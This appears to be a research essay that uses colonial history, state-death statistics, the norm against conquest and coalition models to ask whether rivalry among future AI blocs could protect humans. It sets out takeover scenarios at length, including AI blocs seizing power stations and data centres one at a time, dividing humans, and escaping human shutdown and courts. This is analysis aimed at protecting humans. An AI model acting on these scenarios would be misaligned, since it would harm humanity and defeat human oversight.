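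Other conquests don't fit the rivalry explanation. Spanish soldiers overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires between 1519 and 1533 with no European competitor nearby, and Britain made most of its conquests in India after it had defeated France there. Rivalry probably explains why Europeans took Africa so fast and so completely, including places that no government much wanted. But Africa might not have stayed free under a single dominant power either. Some of it might have faced British merchants and gunboats instead of British governors, which would have been better for some people but still not safe.

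The free-trade zone in the Congo was partly an attempt by the powers to agree that nobody would take the land. Craven argues that the plan to keep the region open to all led to colonial rule there. Free trade required somebody to protect property and keep order, and the powers looked to Leopold for that.

### Testing the analogy with AI

Like the partitions of Poland, the colonial record shows that a balance of power doesn't necessarily protect the weak. But we can't infer from it how likely AI systems are to behave as European powers did, because that depends on which features of the colonial situation also apply to AI systems.

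Several features of colonial conquest carry over to AI. The gap in capability could become much wider than the one between a Maxim gun and an old musket, and humans might not be able to close it by buying technology, as African states tried to do by importing firearms. AI systems may also have their own institutions. Europeans had congresses, ambassadors and a body of law that most Africans could not use, and AI systems might have the agreements closed to humans that Wei Dai described. They could then bargain over human property as Britain and Germany bargained over the Sultan of Zanzibar's mainland territory. As in the colonial cases, rivalry might also lead an AI bloc to seize power stations it had little use for, to keep them from another bloc.

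The most obvious difference from colonial conquest is that humans build and supply AI systems. Europeans could make guns without help from the people they conquered, whereas AI systems currently need people for chips, electricity and repairs. A bloc of AI systems that attacked humans would damage its own supply. This protection weakens as AI systems become able to produce a larger share of their output without human cooperation, and it would be gone if they ran the factories and the grid themselves. Building the systems also gives humans a chance to shape their goals. That influence might last after the systems stopped needing people, but it would also have to last once they designed their own successors.

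Humans also start with legal title to the land, the data centres and the AI systems, under laws that humans wrote. Europeans could disregard African land law without weakening property rights in Europe. An AI bloc that confiscated human assets might be breaking the same law that secured its own contracts, which could worry its rivals. But legal title protects owners only if it is enforced. As long as human courts can have a defiant system switched off, human ownership is much stronger than anything African rulers had in 1885. If AI systems came to handle policing and court records, human title would be more like Zanzibar's, which lasted only until the powers that recognised it agreed to disregard it.

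The difference least likely to fade is that some AI systems may serve people. No European power was an agent of the Africans, but an intent-aligned AI system would keep trying to do what its principal wanted, however independent it became. This protection depends on alignment working and covers only the people who have such a system on their side. In the early 1890s the elite of Buganda, a kingdom in present-day Uganda, helped the British subdue neighbouring kingdoms and received a favoured position in return. People backed by a strong AI bloc could similarly benefit from an arrangement that dispossessed everyone else.

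The colonial comparison may be too mild in one respect, because highly independent AI systems would not need human labour. Colonial governments wanted workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they had a selfish reason to keep conquered peoples alive, though many people in the Congo died despite it.

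## Historical case studies: weaker peoples who gained from rivalry among the strong

Some weaker peoples fared much better amid rivalry among the powers than the Poles or the Congolese did. The Haudenosaunee drew goods, money and concessions from both France and Britain for about sixty years. Siam (now Thailand) stayed independent while Britain and France colonized its neighbours, and Japan became a great power. In each case the stronger powers wanted something from the weaker party, or wanted to keep it from a rival.

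### The Haudenosaunee between two empires

The Haudenosaunee, whom Europeans called the Iroquois, were a confederacy of five and later six nations. They lived south of Lake Ontario, between the French colony on the St Lawrence River and the English colony of New York. Between 1687 and 1696, French-led armies burned the villages and crops of four of the five nations.

In the summer of 1701, the Iroquois confederacy reached two settlements within weeks. At Albany, its leaders placed their beaver-hunting territory, about 800 miles by 400, under the English Crown. According to *Confronting Imperial Expansion*, a chapter of the 2025 book *Iroquoia*, they did not mean to give up the land and expected the English to protect their hunting there. At Montreal, they made peace with France. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Great Peace of Montreal, 1701*, France let them trade freely and buy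 goods more cheaply, and in return they accepted a French settlement at Detroit and promised to stay neutral in any war between England and France.

The Iroquois could bargain with both France and Britain because of where they lived. The easiest route from the Great Lakes to Albany, where English goods were cheaper than French ones, ran through their villages, and each empire feared that the other would get a fort there. In 1711 some Onondaga leaders accepted a large French present of weapons and allowed a French trading house near their village. A few weeks later other leaders accepted a present from an armed New York party and let it pull the building down. In 1716 the Seneca granted a New York agent's request for a trading post at a landing place on Lake Ontario, where five French traders and a smith were already working.

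War raised the price of Haudenosaunee help. *Haudenosaunee Communities and Imperial Warfare, 1744–1763*, a later chapter of *Iroquoia*, draws on the account books of William Johnson, who recruited Haudenosaunee fighters for the British. In July and August 1747 he paid one Mohawk war leader, Gingegoe, £500 for prisoners and scalps, including the scalps of children. By comparison, New York set aside £170 in 1755 for presents to all six Haudenosaunee nations.

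In the next war the British bid against one another as well as against the French. Governor Shirley of Massachusetts promised Haudenosaunee men up to ten shillings a day, while Johnson wanted to pay two. Johnson recorded spending almost £20,000 on Haudenosaunee support between March 1755 and October 1756, yet only two Onondaga men helped the British when the French besieged Fort Oswego. The Seneca, who had about 1,000 fighting men, mostly kept them at home. They still got a British fort, corn in a hungry season, and a promise of a smith and trade goods.

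The British had few substitutes for Haudenosaunee scouts, who knew the country far better than colonial soldiers did. But how useful each nation was depended on where the fighting was. In the 1740s, when the threat lay mostly to the east, Johnson fed and clothed the families of Mohawk fighters but not those of fighters from the western nations.

Johnson set harder terms even before France was beaten. When a neutral Cayuga party asked him for a smith in June 1758, he replied that his smiths were busy with the weapons of men who fought for him. After Britain took Québec and Montréal in 1759–60, the Haudenosaunee could no longer get cash and provisions for military service. Their scouts were as skilled as before, but there was no French army left for them to watch. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, wanted to restrict their supply of guns and ammunition and expected them to go back to hunting.

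France formally gave up Canada in 1763. Britain then drew a line along the Appalachian Mountains to keep settlers off Native land, but did not send enough troops to enforce it. *Haudenosaunee Settlement Patterns and Subsistence Strategies in the Late-Colonial Period, 1763–1783*, also from *Iroquoia*, puts New York's colonial population at about 20,000 in 1700 and 160,000 in 1770. Colonists now wanted land from the Haudenosaunee more than anything else, and they could take it without help.

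The new rivalry between Britain and its rebelling colonies did not restore the confederacy's old position. EBSCO's *Indian Delegation Meets with Congress* describes how the confederacy tried to stay neutral in 1776, but both sides recruited its members and its nations ended up fighting each other. In 1779 American armies burned dozens of villages and their food stores. No Native Americans took part in negotiating the treaty that ended the war in 1783.

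Even the good decades brought hardship. Mohawk leaders who had run short of furs began selling land to settlers. British soldiers dammed rivers and obstructed fishing, and war kept men from hunting. The confederacy's success also harmed weaker peoples. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Native American-Pennsylvania Relations 1681-1753*, Pennsylvania took other Native peoples' land with Iroquois permission.

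### Richard White's middle ground

The historian Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) studies the Algonquian-speaking peoples of the Great Lakes. The "middle ground" was a set of shared practices that Native people and Europeans worked out together, often through useful misunderstandings. White's preface, quoted in Lucas's reading notes (2020), gives the conditions for it: a rough balance of power, a mutual need or desire for what the other had, and the inability of either side to muster enough force to compel the other. Whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them", a phrase of White's that Deloria treats as central in *What Is the Middle Ground Anyway*.

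*Morally Obfuscating the Middle Ground*, a conference abstract, argues that other historians apply the idea outside the setting White described and overstate Indigenous people's agency to create a sense of parity. This can shift the blame for their decline from the colonizers onto them.

The objection helps guard against reading too much into the Haudenosaunee case. Johnson's payments are well documented, but a high price for scouts doesn't show that the two sides were equals, and some of the families receiving his money were going hungry. White's conditions are also demanding. If AI systems could not compel humans, humans would already have much of the protection they hoped to get from rivalry.

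### Siam between Britain and France

In the early 1890s Britain held Burma, to the west of Siam, and France held Vietnam and Cambodia, to the east. Siam offered Britain a treaty in December 1892, according to Chandran Jeshurun's *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (1970), which draws on British and French archives. Under its terms, Siam would cede no land to any foreign power without British approval, and Britain would protect Siam from annexation. Britain refused. When France demanded the land east of the middle Mekong River, British officials advised Siam to hand it over "and save the rest".

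French gunboats sailed up to Bangkok in July 1893, and Siam gave up the territory that makes up much of modern Laos. Britain threatened war only when it believed that France was about to take Siemreap and Battambang, two provinces close to the capital. Lord Rosebery, the British foreign secretary, wanted to keep France out of Siam because he did not want another great military power on British India's eastern frontier or French tariffs ruining a trade that Britain almost monopolised.

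Siam was valuable to Britain as a buffer and a market. It could not defeat France, and British ministers told it not to waste money trying, but it could threaten to side with France. In July 1894 a British diplomat reported rumours that a Siamese prince was negotiating for a French protectorate. The report alarmed the new foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, and led him to review Britain's whole policy on Siam. He saw three options: let France have Siam while Britain took the Malay Peninsula, guarantee Siam's independence jointly with France, or make Siam a British protectorate. Britain could have replaced the Siamese government with its own, but Kimberley thought this would take a considerable military force. He preferred a joint guarantee.

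Britain and France signed a declaration in January 1896 without consulting Siam. According to the text in *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*, a dispatch from the American ambassador in Paris, each promised not to send armed forces into the basin of the Menam (the Chao Phraya, Bangkok's river) or some neighbouring areas without the other's consent. Each also promised not to seek special privileges there. The declaration let them act together to uphold Siam's independence but did not oblige them to defend it.

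The Anglo-French guarantee covered Siam's central region, the Menam valley, but not the rest of the kingdom. Salisbury, the British prime minister, insisted in a published despatch (*The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*) that Siam's rights elsewhere were just as valid, and explained that the central region mattered to Britain "as a commercial nation". The New Zealand Herald's *The Mekong Dispute* reported more bluntly that Siam was guaranteed the Menam valley and that Britain and France had divided the rest.

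The Siamese soon tested Salisbury's assurance by advertising in English newspapers for commissioners to work in eastern Siam, near the French border. The Foreign Office told them it would not allow British subjects to take such posts. In 1904 the *Declaration between the United Kingdom and France Concerning Siam* (UK Foreign Office, 1905) confirmed the earlier promises. France recognised British influence west of the Menam basin, and in exchange Britain recognised French influence elsewhere. Siam ceded Siemreap and Battambang to France in 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

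The 1904 agreement between Britain and France ended most of the rivalry that Siam had exploited. The kingdom survived because neither power wanted to reopen a bargain that kept the other away from Bangkok, but it had lost much of its leverage. Jeshurun notes that by then the British foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, preferred an understanding with France to dealing with Siam directly.

AI blocs might protect human-run assets in the same selective way. If two blocs both depended on a port or a chip factory and each feared the other would control it, they might agree to leave it in human hands. People living elsewhere would get nothing from that agreement, and it might divide their property between the blocs.

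### Japan joins the powers

Japan also began with unequal treaties. In 1858 it signed agreements with five Western states that limited its control over tariffs and, as in China, put those states' citizens in Japan under consular courts. The government that took power in 1868 reformed the legal system, built a modern navy and adopted a constitution.

In July 1894, Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan from 1899. Japan went to war with China days after the agreement, so its victory cannot explain Britain's consent. Legal reform gave Britain a reason to trust Japanese courts with its citizens, but Britain also had reason to want good relations with an increasingly strong Japan.

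Recognition as a "civilized" state did not protect Japan from stronger powers. In 1895 Russia, Germany and France made it return the Liaodong Peninsula, which China had just ceded to it. Russia leased the southern end three years later.

In 1902 Japan and Britain formed an alliance. Each promised to stay neutral if the other fought one power in the region, and to join in if a second power entered the war. Japan could offer a modern fleet close to Russia's Pacific ports, while Britain's navy had commitments all over the world. Britain had explored the alternatives, a settlement with Russia or an alliance with Germany, without success. When Japan fought Russia in 1904–05, Russia's ally France stayed out, and Japan won.

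By then Japan had become a power in its own right, the most secure position any of these peoples reached. It did not gain full control of its tariffs until 1911, and at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919 it failed to get a racial equality clause into the League of Nations Covenant. The British alliance lapsed in 1923 because Britain no longer needed Japan against Russia or Germany and the United States disliked the arrangement. Japan was by then strong enough to survive without it.

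Korea bore much of the harm from Japan's rise. Britain's 1902 treaty with Japan recognised Japan's special interests in Korea. Japan made Korea a protectorate in 1905, the powers refused to hear Korean envoys at The Hague in 1907, and Japan annexed the country in 1910. A weak party that gets into a balance of power may treat those still outside it as badly as the older members did.

Ethiopia falls somewhere between Siam and Japan. It bought guns from competing Europeans, including Italians, and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. But Italy conquered it in 1935–36, when Britain and France cared more about keeping Italy on their side against Germany than about Ethiopia's independence.

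### What these peoples had in common, and what humans could copy

These cases are a poor guide to how often the strategy works, because historians remember the peoples for whom it worked. Burma, Siam's neighbour, tried a similar strategy. In 1885 its king sought closer ties with France as a counterweight to Britain, and British alarm about French influence helped cause the invasion that ended his kingdom later that year. Courting a rival can strengthen a weak party's bargaining position, but it can also convince a strong neighbour to take control before the rival does. Humans who offered their power stations to one AI bloc might provoke another in the same way.

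Still, in all three successful cases, the weaker people benefited from a rivalry it had not created. Humans could not count on a rivalry among AI blocs, because they could not make it last. The blocs might settle their differences, as Britain and France did in 1904, or one of them might win outright, as Britain did in North America. Humans could try to prolong the contest by helping whichever side was behind, but this would work only while their help was enough to affect the outcome.

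Each people also had something scarce to offer. Humans meet this condition while AI systems still depend on human work. Even then, human help could lose much of its value if the contest between AI blocs ended, as the Haudenosaunee scouts' help did when France lost. Coalition models make this idea precise with the concept of a pivotal party, one whose joining turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

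A weaker people also needs spokesmen whom the strong will deal with. Humans have many in their governments and companies, but nobody can make commitments on behalf of them all. The Haudenosaunee experience suggests that such division can help a people or harm it. Rival Onondaga leaders collected presents from both the British and the French in 1711, but during the American Revolution, divisions set Haudenosaunee nations against one another. An AI bloc could divide humans in a similar way by offering one country generous terms to keep supplying it with electricity while other countries tried to cut the bloc off.

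The ability to resist mattered less consistently. Japan and Ethiopia had armies that could beat a European one, and the Seneca could inflict serious losses on an attacker, but Siam relied mainly on its value to two stronger rivals. As long as humans can still cut the electricity to data centres, they are better able to resist than Siam was, if they are willing to accept the consequences. Japan's route would be harder to follow, because humans probably could not make themselves as capable as advanced AI systems and would have to rely on intent-aligned ones.

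## Statistics on the survival of weak states, and the norm against conquest since 1945

Belgium survived between stronger neighbours and Poland did not, and case studies can't show which outcome was typical. In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) summarises her research on "state death", which she defines as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. This includes annexation and some occupations. A state whose conqueror installs a friendly government usually survives by this definition, because it formally keeps its own foreign policy.

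Between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, when the world had about a third as many states as it has today. If roughly 65 states existed at a time, each had about a 0.5 per cent chance of disappearing in a given year, and more than a one in five chance over half a century. About a quarter of all states died violently, but about half of those that have done so since 1816 later came back, as Estonia did in 1991.

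### Which states died

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, used event history analysis, a statistical method that estimates how circumstances affect the risk of an event over time. She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, even after she allowed for their power and alliances. She argues that each rival fears the other will take the buffer and gain strength or a better position, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Almendron's *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* gives Korea in 1905 and Estonia in 1940 as examples. Belgium and Siam survived despite the higher risk, though the finding doesn't mean that most buffers died.

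The book *Resilient Statehood* (June 2026) examines eight states that escaped conquest, including Afghanistan, Nepal and Thailand. In an interview for Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*, its authors attribute the states' survival to diplomacy, concessions, social cohesion, resistance and reform rather than favourable geography. But because all eight survived, it is hard to know how much these methods helped without a comparison with states that tried similar ones and fell, as Burma did.

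The finding about buffers can also be interpreted differently. Two states may become rivals because both claim the land between them, in which case the dispute causes both the rivalry and the death of the state on that land. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) examined territorial as well as geographic routes to state death for this reason in *When States Die*, and Douglas Lemke takes up the same counterargument in *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025). Any human asset that one AI bloc could use against another is at risk if the danger comes from lying between rivals, but if it comes from disputed claims, humans need to worry mainly about the assets that blocs already want for themselves.

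Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. This is mildly encouraging for humans, but her data include no gap as large as the one that might open between humans and far more capable AI systems. A small European state had the same kinds of soldiers, weapons and officials as its larger neighbours, but fewer of them.

Trade did not reliably protect weak states. Fazal reports that African and Asian countries with commercial treaties with powers such as Britain and France were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, never opened diplomatic missions there, and later annexed all three. The lack of missions may not have caused the annexations, since a government has little reason to send an ambassador to a country it expects to annex.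 Still, the pattern weakens the case for expecting AI systems to respect humans' independence merely because they trade with humans.

### Who gets counted

All these figures depend on what counts as a state. The Correlates of War project, whose list many scholars use, counts a pre-1920 state only if it had at least 500,000 people and hosted diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. The Haudenosaunee, for instance, would not qualify. A people that the great powers refused to recognise could therefore lose all its land and independence without appearing in such data.

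According to a note by the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch on *How States Die* (2025), Lemke also counts groups that control territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland, and rebels who can keep a government out of part of its own country. Lemke calls them territorial contenders. In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter covering only the developing world, he finds that death became less likely after 1945 for territorial contenders but not for recognised states.

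This result counts against the usual account that a norm against conquest began to protect states after the Second World War. A norm among recognised states should protect recognised states first, yet in Lemke's data only the unrecognised groups lived longer. He attributes the disagreement with earlier research to his exclusion of the developed world. Much of the decline in state death may therefore have occurred in Europe and other rich regions, which is worrying if the norm is meant to be a model for protecting the weak.

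### Small states since 1648

Maass (2017), in *Small states in world politics*, argues that the survival of small states depends primarily on the international system around them. His count for Europe, which begins with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, reaches as many as 427 small states alongside 19 large ones. The wars with France and the settlement of 1803 later eliminated most of the small German states.

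Several great powers competed in Europe throughout this period. Under this multipolar system, hundreds of small states survived for generations, and then most of them were destroyed within a couple of decades. The number of states in the world grew fastest after 1945, when two superpowers faced each other. Going by these broad periods, we can't predict much about what happens to weak states from the number of great powers. One change around 1800 was that the Holy Roman Empire, whose laws and courts had given small German states some protection, lost its hold as France defeated its members. The larger German princes then gained more by taking their neighbours' land than by upholding the old law.

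### The rule in the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter forbids members from threatening or attacking "the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The Charter allows self-defence, and the Security Council can authorise force against an aggressor. According to Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others*, virtually every government accepts territorial integrity as a fundamental principle, and hardly anyone openly defends annexing conquered land.

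Decolonization then extended this protection to most of the world. The UN began with 51 members and now has 193. In 1960 the General Assembly reversed the old standard of civilization by declaring that a people's lack of political, economic or educational preparation must never be an excuse for delaying its independence.

The new states had their own reasons to support the rule. Many had borders that colonial officials had drawn across older communities, and reopening one border could have led to disputes over all the others. The new states wrote commitments to territorial integrity into the founding documents of the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity. In February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, Kenya's ambassador Martin Kimani told the Security Council that African states had accepted their borders "not because our borders satisfied us", but because they wanted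 something greater, built in peace.

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, traced states' beliefs and practices on the use of force to change borders. In his data, wars regularly redistributed territory from 1648 to 1945, but forcible border changes became much rarer in the following half-century. He counted forty attempts after the Second World War, few of which succeeded.

### The reversal in Kuwait

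Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and announced its annexation six days later. The Security Council imposed sanctions, declared the annexation void and in November authorised force. By the end of February 1991 an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out and restored Kuwait's government. Fazal considers the rescue important for the norm as well as for Kuwait, because norms weaken when nobody enforces them.

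Kuwait is the best example of strong states making some sacrifice to enforce a weak state's rights, and the circumstances were unusually favourable. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was cooperating with the United States and did not use its veto. Kuwait had a great deal of oil, and an Iraqi army on the Saudi border threatened much more. We can't tell from this case whether the coalition would have fought for a poor country.

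### Small seizures continued

In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) collected more complete data on attempts at conquest. He confirmed that attempts to take whole states became rare, but found that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. More recent attackers tend to seize a small area and then try to avoid a war over it, a strategy called the fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

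Altman concludes that states mostly avoid aggression likely to start a war, but have no similar inhibition about changing borders. A state that seizes territory expecting to avoid war can still provoke one. In 1982 Argentina seized the thinly populated Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a fleet and took them back.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a territory is worth 20 to an attacker, and taking all of it carries an 80 per cent risk of a war with losses of 30. The expected loss is 24, so the attacker leaves the territory alone. If it instead takes a tenth of the territory, worth 2, with a 5 per cent risk of the same war, the expected loss is 1.5 and the seizure is worthwhile. Ten such seizures would also be worthwhile if each carried the same small risk, although the chance of completing all ten without a war would be only about 60 per cent.

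Small seizures since 1945 have rarely added up to the loss of a whole state, partly because victims and their allies become more alert after the first one. Humans might find it harder to respond this way. An AI bloc could take over one power station, port contract or block of computing capacity at a time, and each loss might look too minor for a rival bloc to risk a fight over.

### Why conquest of whole states became rare

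Law can't be the whole explanation, because the League of Nations Covenant of 1919 and the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 had already condemned aggression when Italy conquered Ethiopia, Germany annexed Austria and the Soviet Union absorbed the Baltic states. Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2009), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, measured the strength of the norm over two centuries by the treaties that states had joined. The general norm of respect for territorial integrity reduced conflict over territory, while treaties that banned only violent gains were associated with more conflict. Pressure from other states that had accepted the norm had a stronger effect than the treaties did directly. A treaty among AI blocs to recognise human property would similarly depend on blocs being prepared to act against violators.

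Peace treaties and declarations of war have declined along with conquest, and other states often refuse to recognise the results of the wars that still occur. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, attributes these changes to a belief that war itself is illegitimate, because he thinks a norm about territory is too narrow to explain them. AI blocs might share such a belief about war among themselves without applying it to the seizure of human assets, particularly if humans couldn't resist enough for anybody to call it a war.

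American power fits the timing of the decline in conquest better than law does. Woodrow Wilson wanted the League of Nations to guarantee the territory of "great and small states alike", and after 1945 the United States was strong enough to help put the rule into the UN Charter and enforce it. In a balance of power among AI blocs, no bloc could overpower the others, so several would have to enforce the rule together. The Cold War suggests that this might work, since conquest of whole states stayed rare during more than forty years of rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

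Nuclear weapons gave both superpowers an urgent reason to avoid a war over a smaller country, which agrees with Altman's finding that states avoid aggression likely to cause a war. But nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror, as they have protected Russia from the kind of coalition that fought Iraq. They also don't easily explain restraint between small states without nuclear allies. The great powers had shown restraint towards each other long before the bomb. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that between 1815 and 1914 European states never took territory by conquest from one another's established colonies, while they conquered other peoples in the same regions. Fear of a ruinous war among AI blocs might therefore protect the blocs' own territory very well but protect humans only where attacking them could start that war.

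Nationalism makes conquered people harder to rule. Fazal found that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether a dead state comes back, and invaders often underestimate it. But nationalism also causes wars. *Nationalism and the transformation of the state* (2025), a study of historical maps of Europe and later of the whole world, reports a higher risk of armed conflict where state borders and national groups did not match. Resistance would protect humans only if an AI bloc needed their obedience. People can refuse to work, pay taxes or serve in an army. These refusals would matter much less to a bloc that wanted only their land and electricity and could run the equipment itself, although sabotage would still hurt it.

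Conquest may also be less profitable than it used to be, because a country can buy what it once had to seize. This would be good news for humans as long as trading with them cost AI blocs less than dispossessing them. But the evidence for this economic explanation is mixed. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) found that the material value of land largely fails to explain which disputes have escalated since 1945. They argue that states often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that officers trying to advance their careers are often behind such attempts. Some wealth is also still easy to take. An oilfield needs far fewer willing workers than a modern city, which is one reason Kuwait was worth invading. A highly automated data centre would also need few workers, so it would be more like the oilfield.

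Fear of a wider war seems to best explain why states rarely conquer whole countries but still seize small pieces of territory. A general respect for borders does not explain both. The norm against conquest probably adds some deterrence by making outsiders more willing to punish an attacker, which makes a wider war more likely.

### The norm in 2026

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, tried to capture all of Ukraine in 2022 and then claimed to have annexed four more regions. The UN General Assembly condemned the 2022 annexations by 143 votes to 5, but Russia's veto kept the Security Council from acting. Many governments imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but none sent troops to expel the Russian army, as the 1991 coalition had expelled Iraq's from Kuwait. Fazal, who wants the norm against conquest enforced, agrees that Ukraine's sovereignty is probably not worth a third world war.

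RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm as crumbling and warns that other powers may be tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if other states recognise the transfer. A *Book Review* of Burak Kadercan's *Shifting Grounds* lists other recent territorial conflicts, including those between Azerbaijan and Armenia in 2020 and between Thailand and Cambodia in 2025. It also mentions Donald Trump's statements about Greenland, Panama and Canada. Trump's statements matter more than their immediate effects suggest, because the United States did more than any other country to establish the norm. Fazal's 2007 book warned that violent state death could become common again if changes in power or preferences eroded the norm.

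Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory* takes a less dramatic view. It finds that large conquests have waned since 1945 while small, targeted seizures have persisted, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Altman argues that the norm was never as strong as its admirers thought, so there is less of it to lose. Goettlich thinks states are more likely to change how they apply the prohibition than to abandon it.

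Russia's attempt to conquer Ukraine is still unusual in its scale, and most governments still condemn it. But the norm against conquest gives limited protection against a nuclear power, because few states will defend it with their own armies, though many will condemn violations, impose sanctions and supply weapons. It would be risky to assume that AI blocs would do more for humans.

### The norm as a template for humans

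Small states are not, even formally, full members of the international order in the strict sense. Two-thirds of UN members can amend the Charter for everyone if all five permanent members of the Security Council agree, so each of the five can block an amendment, a power no small state has. The five can also block enforcement against themselves or a friendly state. If AI blocs set up a similar council to protect humans, it would work best against a weak bloc that had antagonized all the others, as Iraq had, and worst against the strongest bloc.

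Strong states accepted the rule partly because it came at a convenient time. Fazal notes that the United States had finished its territorial expansion, including the seizure of Native American land, before Wilson began to defend territorial integrity. She adds that some governments keep the rule because they have no territorial ambitions, some because they value stability or fear punishment, and others because conquest has become unthinkable to them. AI blocs might likewise agree to respect human property after they had taken whatever they most wanted. An agreement would help humans much more if the blocs made it while humans still had the assets it was meant to protect.

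The norm against conquest protects a state's existence much better than its influence. The Soviet Union installed a new government in Hungary in 1956 without claiming Hungarian land, and Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter covers political independence as well as territory, so a gap in the text doesn't fully explain these cases. Powerful states found it easier to replace a government than to move a border, and other states found the replacement harder to undo. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although neither country's borders changed. Humans would be excluded in a similar way if they survived and kept their homes and legal title while AI systems chose the officials, managed the budgets and made the important decisions.

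A secure state may also treat its own people badly. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili's argument that fixed borders freed the rulers of weak states from preparing for invasion. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend his borders. After its liberation, Kuwait pressed most of its large Palestinian community to leave. A guarantee to "humans" as a group might similarly protect the governments or companies that spoke for them without protecting everyone else from those governments and companies.

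It is harder to judge whether such a rule can protect a party that differs in kind from those who uphold it. Goettlich shows that the nineteenth-century version did not, because it covered only powers that recognised one another as civilized. The Ottoman Empire was an important part of the European balance, and in 1856 the great powers formally promised to respect its territorial integrity, but they did not treat it as an equal. European states repeatedly took its land, and in 1878 they settled the results of its war with Russia largely without it. Goettlich attributes this exclusion mainly to the empire's Muslim identity.

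The twentieth century gives more reason for hope, because the protected group grew to include peoples whom Europeans had called uncivilized. The Charter rule covers tiny Nauru as well as China, so legal equality doesn't require equal strength. But the newcomers joined by becoming states, with governments, territories and votes at the UN, and colonial rulers let many of them go only after holding on had become a burden. The newcomers also already had a lot in common with those rulers. They could learn the same languages, appeal to European principles of self-determination, and fight with the same weapons.

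Humans would start with more influence over AI systems than colonized peoples had over Europeans, but with fewer of the advantages that later helped those peoples. Former colonies could build states like the others, but humans could not become AI systems and might not be able to follow the reasoning behind the blocs' decisions. Decolonization shows that the strong can extend a rule to people they once excluded, but everyone involved was human. AI blocs would need their own reason to extend the protection of their rules to humans.

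## Coalition models: when a weak party is needed and when it can be left out

An AI bloc has a selfish reason to protect humans if it needs their help to defeat its rivals. How strong the humans are is, on its own, a poor guide to whether the bloc needs them. In a thesis on how parliaments form governments, Samoilova (2026) points out that a party's share of the seats shows how big it is but not whether a majority needs it, and that the two can differ a lot when there are many parties.

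To study when a coalition needs a weak party, game theorists use a simple contest in which each party has a weight and a coalition wins if its combined weight passes a threshold. XYZ Homework's textbook *Math in Society* calls a member of a winning coalition critical if the coalition would lose without it. It also gives an example of a player whose vote can never affect the outcome, so no coalition needs that player to win.

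### Four examples

The Shapley value measures how often a party is needed. If parties join a coalition one at a time, exactly one of them turns it from losing to winning. A party's Shapley value is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is this pivotal party.

In the following examples total strength is 100, and a coalition needs more than 50 to win.

| Strength of the AI blocs | Strength of humans | Shapley value of humans |
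|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 45, 45 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 24, 24, 24, 24 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 30, 24, 22, 20 | 4 | 1/30 |

With three blocs of 30, any two have 60 and win without humans, while one bloc plus humans has 40 and loses. Humans never change the result, so their value is 0.

When two blocs each have a strength of 45 and humans have 10, no party can win alone, but any two can win together. The second party to join is therefore always pivotal. Humans join second in two of the six possible orders, so their value is 1/3, the same as each bloc's.

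Suppose humans have a strength of 4 and each of four AI blocs has 24. Two blocs together have 48 and lose, but with humans they have 52 and win. Humans are therefore pivotal whenever they join third, which happens in a fifth of the possible orders in which the five parties can join a coalition. This gives humans a Shapley value of 1/5, the same as each bloc, although each bloc is six times as strong.

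In the last example, humans are pivotal only if the blocs that joined before them total more than 46 and no more than 50, and only the blocs of 30 and 20 do. These two can arrive in either order, and so can the two blocs that come after humans, so humans are pivotal in 4 of the 120 orders, which gives them a value of 1/30. Even this small value depends on the blocs of 30 and 20 holding exactly half of the total. If humans were slightly weaker, those two blocs would have a majority without them, and the humans' value would fall to 0. If humans were slightly stronger, they could also give a majority to the blocs of 24 and 22, and their value would double to 1/15.

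Other parties can still combine against a pivotal party. Suppose two AI blocs each have a weight of 45 and humans have 10. Either bloc could use the humans' help to beat the other, but the blocs could also join forces and beat the humans by 90 to 10. The Shapley value treats every order in which parties could join a coalition as equally likely, so using it means assuming that the blocs are as willing to combine with humans as with each other.

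The political scientist William Riker predicted that winning coalitions will be minimal, meaning they would lose if any member left. Humans belong to two of the three minimal winning coalitions when there are two blocs of 45, but to none when there are three blocs of 30. *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games* reports that players with less weight tend to have less bargaining power when minimal winning coalitions form, but that this can reverse depending on which ones form. Being small might therefore make humans an attractive partner, but only if some coalition needs them to win.

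### Odd and even numbers of blocs

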